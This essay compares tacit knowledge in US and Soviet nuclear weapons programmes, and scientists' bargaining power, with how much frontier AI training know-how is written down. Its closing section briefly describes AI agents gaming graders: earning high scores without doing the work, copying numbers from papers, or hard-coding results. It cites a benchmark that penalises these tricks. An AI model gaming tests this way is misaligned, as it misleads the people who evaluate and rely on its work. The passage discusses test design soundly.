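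McNamara watched one retiree annotate data from a 1980s test. The retiree explained that many things could affect the quality of such data, and that a reader without test experience might not know to allow for them. "This is all in my head," he said. The archive already held the measurements, and he was adding what a stranger would need to interpret them. He could write only about the problems he thought of, so later readers will probably have questions that his notes do not answer.

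Ron Cosimi, a former nuclear test director, thinks people began recording their knowledge too late. In Gibson's article *Transforming learning* (2026), he recalls that people were too busy during the testing years to preserve knowledge, which "went from one brain to another", and that much of it is now gone. Unrecorded know-how built up in those years because people learned quickly and wrote little down. When the tests ended, those who remained had more time to write, but many of their colleagues had already left.

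A Los Alamos team that started about eight years ago has made more than 100 videos of experts, many of them close to retirement. Until recently the laboratory taught almost all of its weapons courses in person. It has now tried digital tools in one TITANS class, where students submit classified homework online, and the instructor plans to add recorded lectures. About 4,000 employees have taken a general introduction to nuclear weapons, which began in 2019 and is taught partly online and partly in person.

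Another project helps the engineers designing the W93, a submarine warhead and the country's first new nuclear weapon in nearly 30 years. Staff collected the information newcomers need into one online guide, which they estimate saves each person 55 hours of searching. The saving is useful but amounts to only about half of one per cent of five working years. The W93 team is also recording why it makes each decision, which should help the designers of the next weapon more than finished drawings would.

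Old documents are becoming easier to find. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes Terrier, an AI search tool that summarises classified documents and links related ideas. Researchers can now search more than two million documents by asking it questions. Its manager calculated that a person would have needed about 2,000 years to catalogue eight decades of material. The laboratory also uses detailed records from Rocky Flats, the closed plant that made plutonium cores, as it resumes making them itself. Unlike the workers on Fogbank, the Rocky Flats staff wrote down every process, according to the head of the division that looks after the records.

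Even so, training still takes about as long as it did. Leslie Sherrill, a Los Alamos physicist, told Gibson that a person needs 5 to 10 years to become truly productive in weapons design physics. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees gave almost the same figures around 1990. Los Alamos National Laboratory also estimated, in an earlier document, that training weapons engineers took roughly 5 to 10 years, and it aimed to shorten that time.

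One designer gave up on his textbook because the subject was "too dynamic". If the flow of new designs had been the only obstacle, textbook writers could have caught up after testing ended in 1992, and training times should have fallen. Comparing training before and after 1992 is rough, because today's designers learn a different job without tests, and their training might take even longer without the archives. But the comparison suggests that much of the training consists of learning to judge particular cases, which better documents cannot speed up.

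### Three accounts of what happened to the knowledge

Gusterson argues that nuclear weapons science turned inward over three generations. He calls the founders' period "charismatic", the later Cold War "routine" and the years since testing ended "virtual", though he admits the scheme is rather contrived. He calls the process "involution", meaning that scientists put more and more effort into refining their work on a narrow set of problems and get less from it. The founders had to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was possible, while their successors use modern physics to try to understand measurements from the 1950s that have spent decades in filing cabinets.

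If Gusterson is right, the best young physicists might go elsewhere no matter how good the courses were. Several of his interviewees at Livermore found stewardship boring, and one compared it to polishing excrement. McNamara found little such boredom among beginners or veterans at Los Alamos. One young designer told her that working on a nuclear explosion was like reading data from a star. The laboratories may have differed, and some of the people McNamara observed had chosen to spend years on a demanding course, so neither set of interviews is a fair sample of the profession.

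McNamara describes how people remade the knowledge. She argues that it is a mistake to treat knowledge as a commodity to capture and store, because a document loses much of its meaning when people stop doing the work that produced it. No archive could preserve the old cycle of design and testing, so the laboratories needed new work in which newcomers took real responsibility for the weapons. She thinks stewardship largely provided it. MacKenzie and Spinardi had suggested that the knowledge might fade away. McNamara answers that almost 15 years after the last test, nobody had openly challenged the credibility of the American arsenal, even though many experienced designers had gone.

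That is good evidence that the laboratories kept officials' confidence, but weaker evidence that the laboratories' knowledge is still correct, since nobody has exploded one of the ageing weapons to find out. Before 1992, a group of confident designers could learn from a test that they were wrong. Without tests, a group could remain confident after losing the skill that once justified its confidence.

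Sims, the sociologist who stressed the knowledge that connects specialities, argues that weapons know-how changed form. His example is surveillance, in which staff take weapons from the stockpile and examine them for signs of ageing. Los Alamos once had one or two engineers doing this work, but by 2000 it had about 15. When new models regularly replaced old ones, slow changes in materials seldom mattered much. Once the government decided to keep the old weapons, somebody had to learn which changes were dangerous, and the surveillance engineers needed designers to interpret what they found.

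The figures support Sims's claim that the work moved. They do not show that a surveillance engineer could have helped to design a new weapon, a skill that the W93 has made important again. But Sims's account explains why the laboratories did not simply decline as their designers retired. People kept learning about weapons by working with one another, although what they learned was different. Consistent with this, Ritchie (2023) argues in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* that a government would have to take apart the whole network of materials, skills and institutions to make disarmament hard to reverse. The United States stopped testing but kept most of that network at work, so its experience does not show what would happen in MacKenzie and Spinardi's case, in which all design and production stop.

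### Certification as leverage

According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*, all accounts agree that the laboratory directors did badly when they met officials to discuss the future of testing, though the accounts differ in other respects. On the second afternoon, one of the directors said that the laboratories could keep the weapons reliable without tests if they received the same resources as before. Stewardship began with a budget of $4.5 billion a year, which later rose to more than $8 billion, though some of the increase must be inflation. The money paid for a giant laser at Livermore and a machine at Los Alamos that X-rays mock implosions.

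The directors failed to save testing, but they obtained a large and lasting programme because the government needed their certification. A president who wanted to keep nuclear weapons and support a test ban needed credible assurance that the weapons still worked, which only the laboratories could give. In the bargaining formula, the government's loss, L, would have included either the weapons' credibility or the test ban.

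Officials could not easily find anyone else to assess the weapons. A university physicist could check an equation but had not seen the classified test data. Retired designers had seen the data, but most had spent their careers in the same laboratories. The government could ask Livermore to check Los Alamos, and the Chiles Commission wanted more such reviews. Each laboratory had validated its own designs during the testing years, but the commission thought that after 1992 each should also independently review the other's weapons. It found that the laboratories still had difficulty sharing information. Such reviews weaken each laboratory's bargaining position, but they do less to weaken the position of the two together, because both depend on the same programme for money.

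Some critics thought the government needed the designers less than the designers claimed. McNamara notes a disagreement over whether stewardship required people with full design and test skills at all. If factories could remake each part closely enough to the original, officials could rely more on inspectors and production workers. The reports about scratched parts show how hard it is to define "closely enough", but a government determined to depend less on designers could have made some progress this way.

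Threatening to withhold certification was also risky for the laboratories. The director of Los Alamos told the Senate in 1999 that stewardship was working. Refusing to certify a weapon the following year would have cast doubt on the programme that funded his laboratory. In *Repairing Credibility* (2012), Sims and the sociologist Christopher Henke describe weapons scientists as having to repair their credibility after the Cold War. They had lost the evidence that once persuaded outsiders and needed people to accept new kinds. Scientists in that position have strong reasons to be reassuring, so they are more likely to use their leverage to ask for better equipment than to refuse certification.

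It is less clear that individual designers gained bargaining power. After testing ended in 1992, nobody new could get test experience, so the number of people who had it could only fall. A designer who was 30 at the last test is now about 64. The Chiles Commission warned in 1999 that large numbers of workers were reaching retirement age. It recommended making more use of former employees, which suggests that the laboratories still wanted them. A few years later the Government Accountability Office (GAO) counted about 10,200 workers with critical skills across the weapons complex. About 37 per cent of them were over 51, and the average retirement age was 60.

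Scarcity did not automatically bring designers better terms. The commission found that the organisations running the laboratories and plants needed more freedom over personnel to compete for technical staff, so even a manager who knew a designer's value might have been unable to match an outside offer. Two years later the Panel to Assess the Reliability, Safety, and Security of the United States Nuclear Stockpile (2001), led by John Foster, reported "deep morale and personnel problems" in the complex. The panel included Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, and may have been inclined to sympathise with the staff, but designers with a strong bargaining position would presumably have had fewer complaints.

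The physicists who had designed instruments for underground tests fared worse than the weapon designers. McNamara describes their groups as among the most politically powerful at Los Alamos before 1992. Afterwards the laboratory recruited few successors, and by 2000 the average age of technical staff in their division was 49. Their skills were as rare as the designers', and in some ways harder to recover, but the laboratory had much less use for those skills. Some of the physicists spent their last working years asking for money to write down what they knew.

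## Did scientists lose influence because they became replaceable?

The weapons laboratories used certification to obtain money and equipment, but some scientists wanted a say in larger questions, such as who should control atomic energy and whether to build a hydrogen bomb. In the autumn of 1945 they helped defeat a bill that President Truman had endorsed. Less than nine years later, the government revoked the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the most famous of them. In the meantime, soldiers and factories had learned to make bombs. This suggests, but does not prove, that scientists lost influence because the government could manage without them.

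If scientists lost influence because they became replaceable, they should have been most influential before other people acquired their know-how, which in the United States means before about 1949. Governments should have been more lenient with people who had rare knowledge than with others who behaved the same way. And a new technical problem that only scientists could solve, such as the hydrogen bomb, should have restored their influence.

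A president may follow a physicist's advice because he fears the physicist will leave, because the advice convinces him, or because voters admire physicists. Only the first kind of influence is evidence of bargaining power. In each case, it therefore helps to ask what the scientists threatened to withhold, who else could have done the work, and what the government did.

### The campaign against the May-Johnson bill

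The American government probably depended on its bomb-makers most in the first year after the war. According to the Department of Energy's *Postscript*, after staff left Los Alamos, the army thought the laboratory had lost, at least temporarily, the ability to keep implosion bombs ready for use. As a stopgap, the army concentrated on the gun bomb, a simpler design that wasted uranium.

At the same time, Congress was deciding who should control atomic energy. The May-Johnson bill, which the War Department had helped draft, reached Congress on 3 October 1945. It would have created a powerful commission on which military officers could serve, and made breaking its secrecy rules punishable by years in prison. Andrew May, the congressman who sponsored it, at first allowed one day of hearings.

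Scientists at the wartime laboratories were appalled. *December 1945* (Garisto, 2021) describes how they compared notes by telegram and telephone. By the end of October, scientists at the four main Manhattan Project sites had agreed to send representatives to Washington to meet senators three times a week. They formed a federation with a small office and one secretary. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* lists the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a large federation of trade unions among their allies.

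May agreed to a second day of hearings, and by the end of November Truman had withdrawn his support for the bill. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a new bill that put civilians in charge. The scientists did not get everything they wanted, because Congress changed the secrecy rules after a spying case and gave the armed forces a liaison committee. But the act that Truman signed on 1 August 1946 created the civilian commission they had asked for.

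The timing fits the claim about replaceability, but the scientists' methods fit it less well. They lobbied and gave speeches, but did not organise a strike. The closest they came to threatening to withdraw their work was predicting that others would withdraw theirs. In September 1945 the Chicago physicist Samuel Allison warned that if the army kept its secrecy rules, researchers would give up atomic energy and study the colours of butterfly wings. At the hearings Leo Szilard and Herbert Anderson, also from Chicago, said the bill would keep young scientists out of the field. TIME's *THE ATOMIC AGE* reported that some scientists talked of breaking the army's security rules to force a showdown. A scientist can threaten to reveal secrets even after the army has found a replacement.

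The scientists who were hardest to replace did not lead the campaign against the bill. Los Alamos had the scarcest bomb-making skills, but its staff were divided, partly out of loyalty to Oppenheimer, who supported the bill. Many of the strongest objections came from Chicago and Oak Ridge. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an Energy Department history, Ernest Lawrence and Enrico Fermi also found the bill acceptable, and James Conant, a chemist and senior wartime administrator, testified for it. If the government had been responding to the risk of losing its most valuable experts, it would have had more reason to keep the bill.

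Prestige explains this victory better. The public had just learned that physicists had built the bomb, and listened to them with something like awe. Senators also needed their help to understand the subject, and a special committee spent most of November and December learning the basic physics. The scientists' demand was also fairly easy to meet, because the government could accept civilian control without giving up any bombs.

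### The hydrogen bomb and the scientists who refused

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and several American scientists and officials responded by calling for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. The Atomic Energy Commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts chaired by Oppenheimer. Eight of the committee's nine members attended, and on 30 October it reported that none of its members was willing to endorse the proposal (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

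Some of their reasons were technical. They thought an imaginative effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but only a full test could show whether a design worked, and finding one that did might take many tests. They also thought the bomb was so powerful that using it would mean deliberately killing vast numbers of civilians. Six members wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally. Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to make the same pledge.

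*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) describes how the committee lost the argument. The five commissioners split three to two against the bomb and passed the question to Truman. The heads of the armed forces told him it would be intolerable if only the Soviet Union had one. On 31 January 1950, Truman announced that the United States would try to build it.

The committee had given advice, not threatened to withhold work. A government can replace an adviser much faster than a weapons designer, because it needs only another respected scientist with a different opinion. Lawrence, Edward Teller and Karl Compton, a former president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, were all urging officials to go ahead. Rabi seems to have seen this problem during the October meeting. According to the diary of David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, Rabi said the government would decide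 to build the bomb, and the only question was who would be willing to join in.

For several months in 1950, Los Alamos found it hard to replace leading physicists who would not work on the hydrogen bomb. In February Hans Bethe told Norris Bradbury, the laboratory's director, that the project was morally wrong and that he would not even discuss it, though he might change his mind if war broke out. In late March Bradbury reported that Julian Schwinger of Harvard would not come as things stood, and that Richard Feynman's answer was "pretty definitely 'no'". The laboratory then needed theorists more than engineers, and universities were reluctant to release their best ones. Bradbury asked whether Oppenheimer, who had stayed neutral, could be persuaded to help with recruiting.

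The people who refused had rare skills, and the government wanted their help with a new problem. Their refusal should have been scientists' best chance to regain influence, but policy moved in the opposite direction. On 10 March Truman secretly ordered preparations to produce the hydrogen bomb, without waiting to find out whether anyone could design one.

Los Alamos found other people to do some of the work. *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore* (Hacker, 1993) describes how Herbert York, who had received his doctorate from Berkeley in 1949, heard that Los Alamos was short-staffed and flew there in February 1950 to offer help. He and a colleague went on to direct an experiment in the 1951 nuclear tests that employed 54 scientists and technicians from Berkeley. Kenneth Ford was 26 in 1952, when he was working on the hydrogen bomb at Project Matterhorn (*Hydrogen Bomb Physicist's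 Book Runs Afoul of Energy Department*, National Security Archive, 2015). These newcomers were probably not as good as Bethe or Feynman, but Truman only needed a team good enough to build the hydrogen bomb.

The refusals also depended on peace. War broke out in Korea in June 1950, and China entered it five months later. Bethe and other holdouts then reluctantly agreed to consult on the bomb, though Bethe still hoped it would prove impossible. They returned because they feared for their country's security, not because the government offered them better terms.

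The refusals may have done the programme very little harm. In 1950 Los Alamos was still studying an approach different from the one that eventually worked, which Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam devised in March 1951. Extra theorists might have made no difference while there was no good idea to develop, but one of them might have found the working approach sooner.

The scientists were also asking for much more than in 1945. A government gives way only if it would lose more by refusing than by accepting. Suppose the project would have taken a year longer without the absent theorists, and officials counted that delay as a loss of 12 units. They would have accepted a demand that meant a loss of 5. But they believed that giving up the bomb might leave the Soviet Union as the only country with one. If they counted that as a loss of 100, they would have refused even if the delay had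 been eight times as harmful. A failed demand is therefore poor evidence that the people who made it were easy to replace.

### Teller and the second laboratory

Teller's career suggests that a scientist can become more influential even as the government needs his work less. During the war, Bethe wanted his help with the physics of implosion, but Teller insisted on studying the hydrogen bomb. Bethe and Oppenheimer approved, and he worked on nothing else for almost all of the last year of the war. His rare ability presumably helped him get such unusual freedom on an urgent project. But other people finished the implosion work, so the laboratory could do without him.

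Teller left Los Alamos in 1951. The laboratory developed his and Ulam's idea without him and exploded the first full hydrogen device in November 1952. He had little to withhold by then, because the laboratory already had his most valuable contribution.

Yet Teller won his largest political victory in 1952. He wanted a second weapons laboratory, and when the Atomic Energy Commission refused, he took his case to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and to the Department of Defense. By late March he had so many allies that the Commission decided it would have to give in. The new laboratory opened at Livermore in September.

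Teller succeeded because powerful people already wanted what he proposed. The air force and its supporters in Congress wanted more hydrogen bombs sooner, and Teller, a famous physicist, could assure them that a second laboratory would help. If they had disagreed with him, he would have had no obvious way to force them. Oppenheimer had at least as much prestige in 1949, but he was asking officials to give up a weapon they wanted.

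Hacker thinks the usual story of Teller against a complacent Commission is partisan and incomplete. Lawrence already had a site at Livermore, where he was building a giant particle accelerator to make nuclear materials, and he had the young physicists who had worked on the 1951 tests. Gordon Dean, the Commission's new chairman, later said that this "whole raft of young imaginative fellows" had helped change his mind about a second laboratory, and Oppenheimer gave a similar explanation for changing his. So the laboratory became practical more because new physicists were plentiful than because Teller was hard to replace.

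### Could the programme do without Oppenheimer?

In December 1953 the Commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance, and the following June it voted four to one not to restore it. The case involved his past associations with communists, his truthfulness and his conduct in the hydrogen bomb dispute. Officials also stated in writing how much they needed him, which is rare.

Kenneth Nichols, who had helped to run the Manhattan Project and was by then the Commission's general manager, found that Oppenheimer had been "absolutely essential" during the war but was now "far from being indispensable". Nichols explained that other scientists had become more skilled and that Oppenheimer had lost his objectivity by turning to politics. The Commission had used Oppenheimer's services only three times in the previous two years, for two days each time. Joseph Campbell, one of the commissioners who voted against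 Oppenheimer, quoted Nichols's finding in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission* (Campbell, 1954) and called it compelling.

Nichols had made almost exactly the argument that scientists lose their position as others acquire their skills, but his evidence was weak. He was trying to justify removing Oppenheimer, and the Commission decided how often to consult him. Officials who disliked his advice could stop asking for it and then cite how rarely they had consulted him. The Commission used him for six days in two years, which shows how much it wanted his help but doesn't show how well somebody else could have provided it.

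Oppenheimer's lack of importance also does not explain why the government acted. An employer that no longer needs an adviser can let the contract run out. According to TIME's *THE ATOM*, the majority of the board that heard the case wrote that the sensible course might have been not to use him as a consultant, but that the rules did not allow the board to recommend this. The government lost little by excluding Oppenheimer because he was replaceable, but his opponents must have had other reasons for wanting him out.

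The one commissioner who voted for Oppenheimer did not rely on his importance either, and would not have treated scarcity as protection against a serious charge. Smyth (1954), a physicist whose dissent is in the same *Decision and Opinions*, thought Oppenheimer could still be of great value. But he wrote that he would have accepted losing him if he had doubted Oppenheimer's loyalty or ability to keep secrets.

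The record does allow one useful comparison, because the government responded to the same conduct by Oppenheimer in 1943 and again in 1954. His friend Haakon Chevalier had raised the possibility of passing information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused, but in 1943 he told a security officer a false story to protect Chevalier and conceal his name. General Groves learned the name that December and kept Oppenheimer as director. In 1954 the Commission's majority treated the incident as evidence of a defect in his character. Smyth pointed out that officials had known most of the facts for years without finding him unfit.

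This fits the prediction that governments are more lenient with people they cannot replace, but other things had changed besides Oppenheimer's usefulness. The Soviet Union had been an ally in 1943 but was an adversary by 1954, and Oppenheimer had made powerful enemies by opposing the hydrogen bomb.

Officials also worried about Oppenheimer's effect on other scientists. The letter of charges, *K. D. Nichols, General Manager, AEC, to J. R. Oppenheimer*, repeated a report that he had persuaded other outstanding scientists not to work on the hydrogen bomb. Smyth found no support for the charges about the hydrogen bomb. If they had been true, though, Oppenheimer could have harmed the programme far more by discouraging recruits than by refusing to work on it himself, and training a replacement for him would not have solved the problem.

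Scientists protested the loss of Oppenheimer's clearance. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, 493 colleagues joined Fred Ribe, one of its physicists, in signing his petition, at some risk to their careers. An essay published by Caltech argued that too strict a security system would leave the government with fewer competent scientists for secret work, and that an extreme one could treat Oppenheimer's defenders as security risks too. The petitioners asked the government to reconsider but did not stop work, and Oppenheimer never got his clearance back.

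### Soviet physicists and the first bomb

Stalin's government could punish scientists much more severely, so its leniency is easier to recognise. In August 1948 the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected modern genetics, won official backing, and many geneticists lost their posts. Party ideologists then planned a conference to attack relativity and quantum mechanics as unsound philosophy. The organisers called it off in March 1949, five months before the first Soviet atomic test.

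The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), connects the cancellation with the bomb. In one account, Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, tells Lavrenti Beria, the police chief who supervised it, that there would be no bomb without these theories. In another, Stalin tells Beria to leave the physicists in peace because "we can always shoot them later". Both stories are second-hand, and the remark about shooting may be a legend. A similar tale, that officials chose the physicists' honours by looking up the punishments planned for failure, is probably too neat to be true.

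Even without the anecdotes, the contrast between physicists and geneticists is good evidence. Both groups worked under Stalin and faced the same kind of ideological attack within months of each other, but only the physicists were making something he urgently wanted. They did not have to make threats, because he knew that an attack on modern physics might delay the bomb.

This protection did not let scientists choose the terms of their work. Pyotr Kapitsa, one of the most celebrated Soviet physicists, complained to Stalin in 1945 about Beria's management and asked to leave the project. Stalin let him go, and in 1946 Kapitsa lost the directorship of his institute. The bomb project could replace his work, and Kurchatov's team built the bomb without him. Kapitsa spent years in disgrace at his country house but avoided prison, perhaps because of his international reputation.

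### Sakharov's attempts to stop tests

Andrei Sakharov joined the Soviet hydrogen bomb project in 1948 and became one of its most important designers, contributing central ideas to the device tested in 1953 and the more powerful one tested in November 1955. In his *Memoirs* (1990), he recalls giving a toast at a banquet after the 1955 test, in which he hoped that their bombs would explode only over test sites and never over cities. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin replied with a coarse joke, which Sakharov took to mean that scientists should make the weapons and leave others to decide how to use them.

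Sakharov became increasingly worried that fallout from tests would kill people. In 1958 he persuaded Kurchatov to ask Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, not to resume testing, but Khrushchev refused. In July 1961 Sakharov passed Khrushchev a note making a similar argument. Khrushchev rebuked him at dinner in front of the other guests and told him to leave politics to the politicians. Sakharov then helped develop the enormous bomb that the Soviet Union exploded that October.

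In 1962 Sakharov tried to stop a test he considered a needless duplicate, after the Soviet Union's two weapons institutes had each prepared a similar device. He appealed to the minister in charge and telephoned Khrushchev, but the test took place. By then the Soviet government had a second supplier of designs, as the American government had with Livermore. If Sakharov had refused to work, the second institute and his own colleagues of more than a decade could probably have continued without him.

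Sakharov had more success with a proposal that the government could easily accept. In 1962 he passed on a colleague's suggestion that the Soviet Union offer to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, while leaving underground tests legal. The 1963 treaty had these terms. Sakharov thought he might have helped, but Western governments had proposed the same compromise earlier, and the superpowers had their own reasons to agree to it.

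In the summer of 1968 foreign newspapers published an essay by Sakharov calling for intellectual freedom and cooperation with the West. The Soviet government then barred him from secret work. By that time the country had been making hydrogen bombs for more than a decade, so excluding him did it much less harm than it would have in 1953. But he had also made his political views public, whereas earlier he had argued with officials in private. Nobody can tell from this one case whether Khrushchev would have tolerated such an essay in 1955.

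The government remained fairly lenient with Sakharov even after deciding that it did not need his work. In August 1968 a few people demonstrated in Red Square against the invasion of Czechoslovakia, and the authorities sent most of them to prison, internal exile or psychiatric hospitals. Sakharov, by contrast, got a research post in Moscow and stayed free until 1980, when the government exiled him to the closed city of Gorky. His fame, his state honours and the secrets he knew probably protected him more than the chance that he would return to weapons design.

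### Other reasons for losing influence

Prestige explains the victory of 1945, much of Teller's success and the Soviet government's caution in dealing with Kapitsa and Sakharov. But even the most admired scientists could fail. In February 1950 Albert Einstein, Bethe and Oppenheimer discussed the hydrogen bomb on television, and Truman watched. He said afterwards that the country needed great intellects but had to balance them with other kinds of people.

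The growing number of physicists is a stronger alternative, though it is really one way experts become replaceable. By the historian David Kaiser's count, American universities awarded fewer than 200 physics doctorates a year before the war and around 500 a year by the early 1950s. More graduates meant more recruits like York and Ford, even if nobody wrote down anything Bethe knew. New graduates still needed years of training to become weapons designers, so the figures probably exaggerate how quickly the supply of designers grew.

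Cold War suspicion weakened scientists in a different way. The day after Truman announced the hydrogen bomb decision, he learned that Klaus Fuchs had been a Soviet spy. The case therefore cannot explain that decision, but it helped persuade him to speed up the programme in March. Lewis Strauss, one of the commissioners, told the head of the FBI that the case would make many scientists careful about what they said in public. A scientist who might lose a clearance for speaking out has less influence even if nobody else can do the work, and the Oppenheimer case must have made this risk more vivid.

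Scientists also disagreed with one another, though Galison and Bernstein show that they did not form two fixed camps over the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer and Fermi had both supported work on it during the war, and the advisory committee had backed a slower programme since 1947. Strauss used the wartime record against them. But scientists had also been divided in 1945, and the campaigners still won. They were also organised in 1950, since their federation had grown to nearly 2,500 members by 1948, according to FAS's *Our History*. Division probably weakened scientists most when the government already wanted to act and needed only a few respected scientists to support it.

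By 1949 officials had also acquired more expertise of their own. In 1945 senators had needed lessons in physics. Four years later, the Commission had a physicist among its members, Congress had a permanent committee with its own staff, and a military committee followed the weapons programme. But the new expertise was uneven. Robert LeBaron, who chaired the military committee, supported building the hydrogen bomb but admitted in November 1949 that analysts had not yet thought deeply about how they would use it.

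Scientists' influence may not have kept falling. In *Strange Stability*, Matias (2026) discusses a book of the same name by the historian Benjamin Wilson, who argues that experts at universities and think tanks gained power and money during the Cold War by advising the government while also working for weapons makers. Matias cites a naval officer, Michael Axel, who suggests that physicists were unusually influential because governments rarely use nuclear weapons and so must rely on experts' forecasts. If so, scientists could remain influential long after factories had learned to make their bombs, as long as their predictions were hard to check.

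### Which predictions hold

The evidence best supports the prediction that governments would be lenient with scientists they could not easily replace. Groves kept Oppenheimer despite Oppenheimer's lie, which later counted heavily against him, and Soviet officials spared physicists an attack like the one that had ruined geneticists. Sakharov's later treatment shows that fame can also protect a scientist, but fame does not explain why Soviet officials abandoned the ideologists' conference on physics just before the first Soviet bomb was ready.

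If scientists lost influence because they became replaceable, their influence should have peaked before their know-how spread. That fits 1945 but not 1952, when Teller obtained a laboratory from a government that could already build hydrogen bombs without him. The claim also implies that the hydrogen bomb should have restored scientists' influence. It increased demand for physicists and brought new money, but the scientists who gained a say in policy were those who agreed with the government's aims.

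The dates of the American cases alone cannot show why scientists lost influence. Between 1945 and 1950 the army learned to assemble bombs, universities trained many more physicists, the Soviet Union became a nuclear rival, and officials grew suspicious of scientists. Any of these changes could have weakened the scientists' position. Comparisons within a single year are more informative because they hold most of the politics constant. In 1945 the staff of Los Alamos were harder to replace than their colleagues in Chicago but did less to defeat the May-Johnson bill. In 1949 Soviet physicists were more useful to Stalin than geneticists were, and he left the physicists alone.

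Two comparisons are limited evidence, but they suggest that being hard to replace did more to protect scientists from their governments than to help them change policy. These cases don't show what a determined group could have achieved, because the designers of a weapon that a government urgently wanted never stopped work as a group. The physicists who stayed away from work on the hydrogen bomb in 1950 came closest, but they acted separately, and many of their colleagues were willing to take part.

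## Which parts of frontier AI know-how are tacit

The physicists who stayed away from the hydrogen bomb in 1950 had skills that the government could get only from other people. But computers do nearly all the work of making a language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text how to produce more. Because computers need every instruction in a form they can read, the data, code and settings for a training run (the computation in which the model learns) exist as files. If every engineer resigned, the company could in principle run the files again and get much the same model.

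But companies seldom want to train the same model again. To make a better one, staff need to know things the files usually leave out: why they chose those settings, which alternatives failed and what to do if a larger run goes wrong.

Outsiders see even less, because frontier companies, which build the most capable models, keep most of their files secret. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's training data, hardware or methods, citing competition and safety. A secret file is still explicit knowledge, because colleagues with access can read it. Its author is therefore no harder to replace inside the company than if the file were public. Secrecy may make the author worth more to a rival, which improves the author's outside option but doesn't change how long a replacement takes.

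Most first-hand accounts of training come from teams that publish their work, such as the Allen Institute for AI, the company Hugging Face, and Marin, a project led from Stanford. Their models are much smaller than frontier models, so their accounts probably leave out some problems that the largest companies face.

### Choosing data and trusting small experiments

A team first collects text from web pages, books and computer code, removes what it considers bad, and decides how much of each kind to use. The Allen Institute publishes the data for its OLMo models and the programs that filtered it. Frontier companies keep their mixtures secret, but a mixture can be written down as a list of sources and proportions. Staff still have to judge which text is good and how changing the proportions will affect a much larger model.

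Developers are putting part of that judgement into writing. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop whose participants included staff of frontier companies, found that developers use language models on a massive scale to filter training data. To set up such a filter, someone has to write an instruction telling the model what good text is, and the next person can edit that instruction without having the first person's eye for text.

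Teams cannot afford to try every idea at full size, so they train small models and extrapolate. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) published a well-known formula for this:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the amount of training text. A team estimates the other five values from small runs and then uses them to calculate the loss of a large run. The formula is public. Companies keep their own estimates secret, but they do write them down.

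Knowing when to trust the extrapolation takes judgement. Suppose that method A has an error of 1.00 in a small experiment, and that each tenfold increase in computation cuts the error by 10 per cent. Method B starts at 1.10 but improves by 15 per cent each time. After one tenfold increase, A still has the lower error, at 0.90 against 0.94 for B. After two, B is ahead, at 0.79 against 0.81. Anyone could calculate where B overtakes A if the measurements were exact, but with a few noisy runs, somebody has to decide whether B is really improving faster and whether finding out is worth a hundred times the computation.

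In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) reports that the time fell from 45 minutes in June 2024 to under 3 minutes by May 2025. Some of the improvements also worked in much larger models. The most notable was Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's parameters, which according to *Aster* (2026) helped to train Kimi K2, a large Chinese model. Anyone can read the code for every record, but the code does not show which improvements will still work in a larger model.

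### Rescuing a training run

A large training run can occupy thousands of processors for weeks, and it may fail in ways that no small experiment revealed. In 2022 Meta published the logbook its engineers kept while training OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters, on 992 graphics processors. Over two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the engineers replaced more than 100 machines. Sometimes the loss, which should fall steadily, shot up. The engineers then went back to an earlier saved copy of the model and lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. At one point they changed the method of adjustment, then changed it back when progress stalled.

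The logbook shows what the engineers did, but not always how they knew when to wait and when to step in. Other teams have since turned some of this judgement into rules. For example, while working on OLMo 2, the Allen Institute traced some sudden jumps in loss to documents that repeated the same short sequence many times. It then wrote a filter that removes such documents, and even an engineer who has never seen such a jump can use it.

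*The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes a subtler failure at Hugging Face. A team there had trained a three-billion-parameter model on about 1 trillion of a planned 11 trillion tokens, or word fragments, when test scores showed it doing worse than an older, smaller model had at the same stage. The team worked through the differences between the two runs and found that the code for splitting the model across processors had mistakenly given several of them the same random starting numbers. It fixed the code and started again.

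The engineers could suspect a fault only because they had some idea of how good the model should have been by then. They had trained its predecessor and kept the scores, so they relied partly on experience and partly on good records. Readers of the playbook can now check for this mistake, though the next team will probably make a different one.

Marin's staff also record failures. They open a public page for each experiment before it starts and add the results as they arrive. When the loss of a 32-billion-parameter model kept jumping, they tried several fixes before replacing part of the model's design, and they wrote up the fixes that failed. These records include the reasons for the settings, which a settings file leaves out, but they cover only problems that Marin has had. A company with a far larger cluster will probably run into other problems that only its own staff will have seen.

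### Designing tasks and tests

Developers then improve the model by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The general method is public. The tasks and graders are computer files, most of them secret. AI systems can now help write them. An employee of a frontier company told the workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand of these training environments, far more than he could have made himself.

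People need judgement here to foresee how a model might earn a high score without doing the work, and so do designers of tests for AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with tools. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could reproduce published results, and gave a score of zero if an agent copied the number from the paper or typed it into the program instead of computing it. Such a rule takes one line to write, but someone must first have seen or imagined the trick it forbids.

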